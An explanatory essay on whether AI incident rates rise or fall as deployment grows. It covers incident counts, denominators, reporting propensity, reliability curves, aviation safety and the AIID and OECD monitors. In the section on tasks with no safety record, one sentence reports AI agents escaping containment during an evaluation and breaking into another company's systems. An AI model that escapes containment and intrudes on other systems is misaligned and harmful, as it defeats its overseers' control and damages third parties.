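# Do AI incident rates rise or fall as deployment grows?

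## What an incident rate is, and why a count is not one

An AI incident rate is the number of harmful events involving artificial intelligence divided by the amount of use that could have produced them, such as crashes per million miles driven or harmful replies per million conversations. Nobody has such a figure for most AI systems. The public instead has a count of incidents, which is rising. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that human editors assemble mostly from news reports, held 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

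A 55 percent rise in recorded incidents in one year could mean that AI became more dangerous to use, but the two totals also fit other explanations. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, and the same share of harms reached the database as the year before, then each use became safer on average. If newspapers covered AI failures more eagerly, the danger may not have changed.

### What goes into the count

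The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated news monitor called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. For example, a driverless car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while a fault that engineers find in the car's braking software before anyone gets hurt is a hazard.

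The AIID includes near harm as well as actual harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually does not. So a manufacturer that fits a working automatic cut-off keeps most such events out of the record, while one that relies on alert workers does not.

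In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" is an event that sharply raised the risk of an accident, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on what "incident" means in AI as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. Two databases can therefore cover the same year and report different totals without either being wrong. The totals also don't reflect severity, because a death and a court filing that a lawyer had to correct can each count as one record in the AI Incident Database.

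### Three factors in every count

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or devices in use. Total harm is the number of harmful events that took place, and the incident rate, or harm per use, is total harm divided by exposure. The rate and the total can change by very different amounts. According to the AIID's page on definitions, aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The number of deaths has fallen by much less, because passengers now fly many more miles.

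No database contains all the harm, which brings in one more quantity. Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that end up in a given record. Both Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology the point that a raw count mixes all of these together:

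**recorded count = exposure × incident rate × reporting propensity**

An invented example shows how badly the left-hand side can mislead.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | ×4 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | ×½ |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% | ×2 |
| Records in the database | 50 | 200 | ×4 |

Each use became half as dangerous, but twice as many people were harmed. Someone deciding whether to use the system should care about the lower risk per use, while a hospital treating the injured will notice the larger number of patients. Someone who sees only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that the problem quadrupled.

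The same identity holds for changes, so growth in the count equals growth in exposure times growth in the rate times growth in reporting (here, 4 = 4 × ½ × 2). An analyst who wants to know only whether the rate is rising or falling doesn't need to know what share of harms goes unreported, as long as that share is constant, because it cancels when one year is divided by another. Much of Mengesha and colleagues' method relies on this cancellation.

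The AIID totals grew by a factor of 1.55. If use doubled over the same period and the share of harms reaching the database stayed the same, the incident rate fell by about 22 percent. If that share halved instead, the rate rose by 55 percent.

The denominator of an incident rate has to measure exposure to the kinds of incident being counted. ChatGPT's weekly user count doesn't do this for the AIID total, which also includes car crashes, wrongful arrests and scams that use deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people). That user count nearly tripled in 2025, from about 300 million in January to roughly 850 million in December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Dividing the AIID total by it would misleadingly suggest a steep fall in harm per use.

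### How much harm gets recorded

Reporting propensity is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate, and it is probably low. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Losses compound across the filters, so if 60 percent of cases passed each one (an invented figure), fewer than 5 percent would pass all six.

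Surveys of consumer fraud, a related problem, have found figures of that size. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American complaints organisation. The share of AI harms that gets reported surely varies a great deal by type. A fatal robotaxi collision will almost certainly make the news, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes probably won't.

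A low share of incidents reported would do little damage to trends if it were stable, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, identifies two opposing pressures on the AIID. Public attention brings in more reports just as usage grows, which creates a false link between reports and usage. As AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage. The proposal tentatively suggests that underreporting has the larger effect, but does not measure this.

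The count also depends on how much editors search. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records between February and April 2026, many of them for older events, after its editor ran concentrated searches of Balkan and Southeastern European media. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July, the editor cautioned against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. A change in the count that comes from how people find, define or record events, rather than from a change in harm, is a reporting artifact.

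Driverless cars allow a direct check of the AIID's counts, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's driverless-car incidents with those mandatory reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded between zero and 22 collisions, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not make them match.

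They also divided incidents by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downward. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it does not establish that the cars became safer. But the comparison does show that a flat count is not evidence of a flat rate.

### Choosing what to divide by

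Miles suit cars because nearly everyone agrees that distance driven is a sensible measure of a car's opportunity to crash. Elsewhere, the unit is disputed. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) examines health care, where AI systems already influence diagnosis, triage and treatment, and finds three plausible units.

The finest denominator is the model output, which includes every prediction, risk score or flag, even the many that no clinician sees. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and hospitals cannot trace from current records which of them contributed to a bad outcome. A coarser denominator is the AI-assisted decision, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This measures use at the point where AI affects care, but most electronic health records do not yet log such decisions as a separate category. The coarsest denominator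 is the patient encounter in which any AI was active. Hospitals could estimate the number of these encounters from existing data, but the count would treat a trivial background score the same as a decisive diagnosis.

The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a hospital has 100 adverse outcomes involving AI in one year and 150 in the next, while its use of AI grows unevenly (the numbers are invented):

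| Unit of exposure | Year one | Year two | Adverse outcomes per thousand units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10 → 12.5 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 30,000 | 5 → 5 |
| Model outputs | 1 million | 3 million | 0.1 → 0.05 |

The harm is the same in every row, but the rate rises, stays level or halves depending on the denominator. None of these is the true rate. The top row is most useful to a patient about to be admitted, because the patient faces the risk of a whole hospital stay, not of a single model output. A developer will prefer the bottom row, where it could lower the rate without preventing any harm by having the software generate more outputs. Santoro makes the related point that each choice of denominator implies a different theory of where responsibility lies.

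Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat exposure as part of what an evaluator measures, and object to adding it afterwards as a correction. Their position seems right, but an awkward consequence is that anyone who picks the unit of exposure after seeing the data can often determine whether the rate appears to rise or fall.

Some fields lack even a poor estimate of the denominator. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers need not disclose when they use AI in screening, so the number of decisions it affected is unknown. Even a well-measured rate does not establish that AI caused the incidents. To learn whether AI caused adverse outcomes in a hospital, researchers would have to compare care with and without AI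 under controlled conditions.

### From two trends to a category

Mengesha and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which the analyst must first settle on a monitoring question. The question has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable risk event and a timeframe. Their question for driverless cars is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur among autonomous vehicles, per million miles on US public roads, in each calendar year.

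The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by a combination of partial sources, then by expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or they cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result is only as good as the weaker of the two estimates. The directions of the two trends then place the question in a grid:

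| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Escalating cases need urgent attention, and Concentrating cases need measures aimed at the shrinking group whose risk is getting worse. Cases are Unclassifiable when the evidence doesn't show which category they belong to.

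The simple version of the scheme labels a system Mitigating if its incident rate stays constant while exposure rises. That label suggests progress, even though the system is as harmful per use as it was the year before. In the statistical version, the analyst gives each of the four estimates a margin of error, and a computer draws thousands of possible values from within those margins. Any draw in which either trend changes by less than about 5 percent is labeled Unclassifiable. The result is a set of weights across the labels rather than a single label.

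US regulators' records show 537 crash reports for driverless cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, partly by extrapolating from the market leader's announcements. On those estimates, the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crash reports per million miles. Their method put 91 percent of the weight on Mitigating, but that percentage depends on margins of error they set by rough judgement. At the 2024 rate, 1,021 crashes would correspond to only 108 million miles, so the mileage estimates would have to be badly wrong for the rate not to have fallen.

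Crash reports still nearly doubled. Under a Mitigating trend, total harm can be large and growing whenever exposure rises faster than the rate falls, as in the invented example above and as the same researchers found for chatbot conversations about self-harm. They add that a full account would subtract the harm AI prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have had on the same roads. The categories don't subtract prevented harm or show how large the harm is. Because the method compares only two periods, it also misses a spike that rises and subsides within one of them.

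Several of their other cases were rated Unclassifiable. For wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition match, they found a handful of documented cases a year but no inventory of searches by state and local police, who conduct most of these searches. AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams were Unclassifiable because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported, so there was no reliable exposure figure to divide by.

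## Why rates might fall with experience or rise with capability

Driverless cars are unusual among AI systems in having both a crash count and a mileage estimate. For systems that lack either figure, people tend to argue from the history of other technologies. Optimists cite aviation, where the risk to each passenger has fallen for half a century. Pessimists cite nuclear accidents, drivers who take more risks once they wear seat belts, and AI's spread into new kinds of work. Both sides have evidence, but much of it concerns different quantities.

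### How failure rates fall with use

A learning curve is a regular fall in failures per use as experience accumulates. The idea comes from manufacturing, where each doubling of total output tends to cut the cost of a unit by a similar percentage. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found the same pattern in the failures of machines under development. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the relation as:

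**failure rate = α × t^(−β)**

Here t is accumulated operating time, α sets the overall level, and β, the growth slope, sets how quickly the failure rate falls. In industrial reliability tests, β is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. Each doubling of operating time multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β), so at those values the rate falls by 19 to 34 percent per doubling.

In an example from NIST, a system fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, with three failures in the first 145 hours and two in the last 690. The average is about 187 hours per failure, but the fitted curve (β = 0.437) gives 333 hours per failure at the end of the test. The average over a system's whole history can therefore make an improving system look worse than it now is.

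In the 1970s, the statistician Larry Crow turned Duane's curve into a probability model by treating failures as random events whose expected rate changes over time. Analysts can use the model to put a margin of error on the slope and test whether an apparent fall in the failure rate could be due to chance.

The improvement comes from engineers repeatedly running the system, finding the cause of each failure, and redesigning the system to remove that cause. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes this cycle. The improvement slows because the rarest faults take longest to appear. The paper also introduces a simpler model, in which failures are frequent for a short time and then occur at a constant rate.

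That simpler model can produce a false learning curve. Suppose a machine fails ten times in its first 100 hours and once every 100 hours after that. Its cumulative average falls from 10 failures per 100 hours at hour 100 to 1.9 by hour 1,000 and 1.1 by hour 10,000, even though the machine stopped improving after hour 100.

Use makes a system more reliable only if somebody notices its failures, investigates them and pays for the repairs. Liability and regulation matter largely because they give a company a reason to pay. A low reporting propensity therefore lowers the incident count and leaves the causes of unreported failures in place. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of methods for testing defence systems, notes that engineers can also raise reliability before a system is used, through analysis at the design stage, which helps with systems such as satellites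 that they cannot test in operation.

### Falling rates and rising totals

If each doubling of use cuts the incident rate by 20 percent, total harm grows by 60 percent with each doubling (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). After ten doublings, the rate has fallen by 89 percent and total harm is 110 times its original level.

| Growth slope (β) | Change in rate per doubling of use | Change in total harm per doubling of use |
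|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −19% | +62% |
| 0.6 | −34% | +32% |
| 1.0 | −50% | none |
| 1.5 | −65% | −29% |

Total harm falls only when each doubling of use cuts the rate by more than half, which requires a slope above 1. All of NIST's typical range is well below 1. If AI products follow an ordinary reliability curve, total harm will grow as use grows, even when the engineering goes well.

The table applies when yearly use and accumulated experience double together, as they do while use grows by a steady percentage. Once yearly use levels off, experience keeps accumulating and yearly harm starts to fall. A system with ten billion past uses and a steady one billion a year takes ten years to double its experience. On the 20 percent curve, it then causes 20 percent less harm a year than at the start.

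### What aviation achieved, and how

Aviation did much better than the typical curve. MIT News' *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer* reports Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's finding that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement overall. Barnett estimates that the risk has recently fallen by about 7 percent a year.

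IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, compared with 1.42 in 2024 and a five-year average of 1.27. Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, but 241 of the 2025 deaths were in a single Air India crash. Accidents are so rare that it is hard to judge the trend from one year.

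Total harm fell too. Paul Hayes, director of safety at the aviation data firm Cirium, estimates that yearly passenger deaths have dropped by about 80 percent since the 1990s while passenger numbers have more than tripled, so the risk per passenger is about one-seventeenth of what it was. The rate halved about four times while passenger numbers doubled fewer than two times, so aviation easily met the condition for falling total harm.

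Slow growth in air travel helped keep aviation's total harm down. When the rate of harm falls by 7 percent a year, as aviation's did, total harm shrinks as long as use grows by less than about 7.5 percent a year. If use of an AI product doubled in a year while its rate of harm fell by the same 7 percent, total harm would rise by 86 percent.

The aviation industry also had many accidents to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) reported that about 214,000 civil aircraft accidents were investigated in the United States between 1938 and 1987. Fewer than 2 percent involved airlines, and most involved small private aircraft.

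The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later added ways to learn from events short of a crash. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), it began programmes in the late 1990s that let pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report safety problems without punishment. It now pools safety data from operators responsible for 99 percent of US airline operations. The reports revealed that the alarm warning pilots they are flying too close to the ground went off so often without apparent cause that they had begun to disregard it. Analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, and two changes made them less common. The FAA can still revoke the right to operate of an airline that will not comply.

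Fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits a joint safety team it formed with the industry, as well as new aircraft and new regulations, but no comparison separates their effects. Differences between countries suggest that institutions matter. Barnett and Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, although airlines in both groups can buy the same aircraft.

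Accident rates are less closely linked to any one institution. IATA found that states completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had the highest completion rate, 81 percent, but its accident rate in 2025 was about twice the world average.

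Success may also weaken the learning that produced it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) cites decades of research in which success often bred complacency and failure prompted improvement. The paper examines whether airlines can keep learning now that accidents are so rare, and considers near misses as a substitute for accidents to learn from.

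Even aviation's safety record depends on what is counted. IATA counts damage above $1 million as an accident and has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder events now qualify and the published rate understates the improvement. Barnett and Torra's trend excludes an estimated 4,760 deaths worldwide linked to Covid-19 transmission on aircraft between March 2020 and December 2022. That is about seven times the number of passengers killed in crashes from 2020 to 2024, according to Hayes's figures.

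### Accidents that experience may not remove

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a much less hopeful theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the theory rests on two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called normal accidents.

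At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control-room instruments gave partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected, which did not include this combination.

Perrow also thought that extra safeguards could make matters worse by adding complexity. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium as a safety feature, and in 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

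Normal accident theory predicts a rising incident rate less clearly than its reputation suggests. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), an entry on a US government patient-safety site, attributes to Perrow the view that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever safety steps people take. Perrow wrote that "normal" described a property of the system, not how often accidents happen, and he accepted that they are rare. These accounts are partly compatible if "over time" refers to accumulated risk. If the chance of an accident stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one over a century is 63 percent.

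On that reading, the theory implies that experience can lower the rate only so far. The rate could fall for years and then level off above zero, and the remaining accidents could be severe.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but think he gave up too early, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy (backup parts and extra safeguards). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, restricts how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

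Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. They are replying to a rival school of researchers who had used these examples as proof that well-run organisations can operate complex, tightly coupled systems safely. I think Dulac and colleagues' reading fits the evidence better, and it means that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system.

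For AI, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems and their surroundings form complex systems, which are prone to rare but very large cascades of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must describe how its parts actually interact. A chatbot leaves a good deal of slack when a person reads its answer before acting on it. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, leaves much less if it can change live records without approval. Perrow's theory therefore applies to some uses of AI far more than to others, and a short incident record cannot rule out such rare cascades.

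### Users and attackers who adapt

People may respond to a safer product by taking more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this after new rules required seat belts and other safety equipment in cars, and that this offset at least part of the benefit. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at a target level, which would cancel most safety gains.

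The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wilde's. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review from 2000 by James Hedlund, which found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. Hedlund identified four factors that influence it: whether people notice the safety measure, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

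Many uses of AI score highly on all four. Users notice when a new model makes fewer mistakes, checking its work takes time, and nobody forces them to check. In an invented example, a model makes 10 serious errors per thousand answers and its users catch 80 percent of them, so 2 get through. A better model makes only 5, but its users relax and catch half, so 2.5 get through and the incident rate rises by a quarter. When errors halve, the incident rate rises only if the share that users miss more than doubles. If users of the better model had still caught 70 percent, the rate would have fallen to 1.5.

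A related argument concerns severity. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) compares AI to a climber whose chalk helps her get higher before she falls. If a safety measure only postpones an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful, that failure will be worse. The argument is valid, but its assumptions are strong, and it does not apply if the measure prevents the failure altogether or limits the damage. It does identify a real drawback of suppressing small failures, since engineers learn from them.

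Unlike mechanical faults, attackers adapt to countermeasures. When a bank blocks one kind of fraud, criminals have a reason to look for another. Interference with satellite navigation is a current example in aviation. According to IATA, reports of jamming, which blocks the signal, rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing, which feeds aircraft a false position, rose by 193 percent. Flights grew by only 2 percent from 2024 to 2025, so traffic is unlikely to explain much of the increase, though more diligent reporting might.

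Incident rates can fall even when adversaries are present. Barnett and Torra include deliberate attacks in their long-run aviation trend, and the rate still fell 39-fold. But airlines can screen passengers and control who enters a cockpit, while the maker of a public AI system usually has less control over who uses it.

### Tasks with no safety record

New capabilities let people use AI for kinds of work where no one has yet learned from experience. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents, while AI developers lack that operating experience. As an example of a new kind of harm, they cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. A record of harmless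 chatbot conversations would have been little help in estimating that risk.

Experience can also mislead people. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. Each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable, until a launch in freezing weather killed all seven astronauts. Sociologists call this drift the normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues see the same reasoning when an AI company treats one uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe. They want developers to produce new safety evidence for each generation of models, and propose an AI counterpart to the independent board that investigates US air accidents.

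Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases are all disasters and so cannot show how often such drift ends in one. A missing safety record also means only that the incident rate is unknown, and the true rate could be lower than that of the people who previously did the work.

### Three questions about one trend

Whether AI is getting safer may have different answers for one system over time, a new model doing an old task, and AI as a whole as it moves into new tasks.

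Duane's curve applies most directly to one system over time, but few AI products stay the same for long. Developers often replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name, so part of the product's recorded experience comes from a system that no longer exists. A major redesign can raise the reliability a system eventually reaches but also introduce new faults, which need another round of testing to remove.

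When a new model takes over an old task, the best historical comparison is probably between generations of jet aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives ten-year average rates of fatal accidents:

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early commercial jets | 2.45 |
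| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computer limits on dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 |

Designers aimed each of the later changes at a known cause of crashes. Accidents from loss of control in flight, for instance, were 91 percent rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Some of the gap between generations has other causes, because the averages for the two oldest come from earlier decades, when training and air traffic control were worse. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus leaves out the Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing, because investigators have not yet classified it.

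The Boeing 737 MAX is the counterexample. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the version in the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The paper concludes that a component's good performance does not make the whole system safe, and applies this lesson to AI models that score well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

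As AI spreads into new tasks, its average incident rate can change because the mix of uses changes, which is called a composition effect. In aviation, this effect lowers the average. Fourth-generation jets, which are safer than older ones, made 59 percent of flights in 2025. As that share grows, the overall accident rate will fall even if no type of aircraft becomes safer.

In AI the same effect could work in the other direction. Suppose that chat causes 1 harm per million uses and agents cause 20. Over some period both rates halve, while agents grow from 1 percent of use to 20 percent (the figures are invented):

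| | Share of use, before | Harms per million, before | Share of use, after | Harms per million, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99% | 1 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Agents | 1% | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| All uses | 100% | 1.19 | 100% | 2.4 |

The average rate doubles even though each kind of use became half as dangerous. With these rates, the average rises once agents exceed about 7 percent of use. Agents' share of the harm rises from 17 percent to 83 percent.

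Holding the mix constant removes the composition effect. The average then halves, from 1.19 to about 0.6 at the original shares, or from 4.8 to 2.4 at the new shares. That halving is the right figure for judging whether the products improved. The increase from 1.19 to 2.4 is also real, and it matters to an insurer or regulator who has to deal with the harm from people's actual use of AI.

Even the higher average depends on counting one agent task and one chat as equal use. If an agent task replaces 30 chats, 10 harms per million tasks equals one harm per 3 million chats replaced, which is lower than the rate for chat.

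## Incident counts drawn from news reports

The two best-known counts of AI incidents both come from news reports. Human editors choose the events in the AIID, and language models choose those in AIM. Both counts have risen steeply, but they depend on what journalists cover and how each database turns articles into entries, and both of these have changed over the years.

### How an event becomes an entry

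An AIID record begins when someone submits a news report or an editor finds one. An editor checks whether the event meets the database's threshold for AI involvement and caused harm or near harm. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the report to the existing record. If not, the editor creates a new record with an incident number, a title and the date of the event. Stanford HAI says this manual process produces higher-quality records but is slow and favours highly visible cases.

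The AI Incident Database's editors merge reports of the same failure, so a heavily covered failure counts only once. Its *Enterprise AI systems* listing counts Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly showed gender bias in ranking candidates, as one incident with 34 press reports. In October 2025 the whole database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Even with merging, publicity can still raise the count, because a famous crash can lead reporters to cover later crashes they would otherwise have ignored.

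Very different events meet the threshold, and each counts as one incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a bus that a navigation system sent to a low bridge, injuring seven people, and a chatbot that insulted a user who had asked for help with code. A later roundup by Atherton has one record for more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. If scammers reach more victims with each operation instead of running more operations, the count will not reflect the extra harm.

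AIM handles far more text. According to the OECD, its software runs daily and works like this:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events".
2. AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
3. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
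4. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If one article describes an incident and two describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
5. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
6. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them covers the same event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

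AIM relies on language models for its main judgements, and the OECD does not verify the articles. But AIM covers many languages and adds events within days.

### The two series

The AIID lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. AIM recorded about 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. In 2025, AIM therefore recorded almost eleven times as many incidents as the AIID.

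For 2026, the best available figures from the AI Incident Database are counts of new records. The database's roundups, including Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026), give the incident numbers in each three-month batch. The last row of the table uses the newest incident number on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page.

| Period | New AIID records |
|---|---|
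| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| 1 August to 19 September 2026 | 79 |

The last period is only seven weeks long, so editors were adding records about as fast as in the previous one. These figures count records by the date editors created them, while the yearly totals count events by the date they happened.

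The batches from February to mid-September 2026 add up to 336 records. That number is not comparable with the 362 incidents for 2025, because many of the 336 records are for incidents that happened in earlier years.

AIM's running total, which includes hazards as well as incidents, stood at about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 and, according to the OECD, at about 19,565 in early December. That is roughly 33 new entries a day. Incidents alone peaked at 435 in January 2026, or 14 a day. If incidents continued at anything like that pace, more than half of the new entries were hazards, and it would be wrong to describe the total as 19,565 AI incidents.

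### Incidents as a share of AI news

The front page of the OECD's *AIM* has a chart of incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. It shows a slight fall, and the OECD comments that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", even though their number has grown.

News volume is a poor measure of AI use, so a falling share of incidents in AI news is weak evidence of a falling incident rate. Much AI news concerns investment, share prices, new products and regulation. If the press writes twice as many stories about investment, incidents make up a smaller share of the news, even if people use AI as much as before and it harms them as often. Ordinary use produces almost no news. A company that moves a million customer calls to a chatbot may get one article or none.

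Suppose that AI events in the news double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, while incidents and hazards rise from 30 to 50 (the figures are invented). Their share of AI events falls from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, regardless of how much use grows. But recorded incidents and hazards per use rise by 11 percent if use grows by half over the same period, and fall by 83 percent if it grows tenfold.

Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news makes some sense as a correction for media attention. If journalists' interest in every kind of AI story grows at the same pace, that growth cancels out. But the correction doesn't adjust for how much AI is used, so the result would track total harm rather than harm per use. The assumption of equal growth is also doubtful, because a boom in business coverage need not make a newspaper more likely to report a wrongful arrest.

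The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same approach to types of harm. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes gained share, some rose and fell intermittently, and others declined. A theme's share can decline even when its number of entries grows. For example, if privacy cases went from 20 out of 100 entries to 50 out of 300, their share would fall from 20 to 17 percent while their number more than doubled.

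### How the counts move without any change in harm

Incident totals for past years keep growing. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4 percent, which implies 149 for 2023, or 21 percent more than the earlier edition reported. Comparing the 2024 edition's figure for 2023 with the 2025 edition's figure for 2024 would give an increase of 89 percent.

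The 2026 edition gives the same count for 2024 as the previous edition, 233, so when it compares this with 362 in 2025, it is probably comparing two early counts. That is fairer than comparing an early count with a revised one, but both figures will be too low because editors are still adding records of earlier events. Of the 148 records they added between May and July 2026, at least 37 concern events in 2025 and at least another ten concern events from 2020 to 2024.

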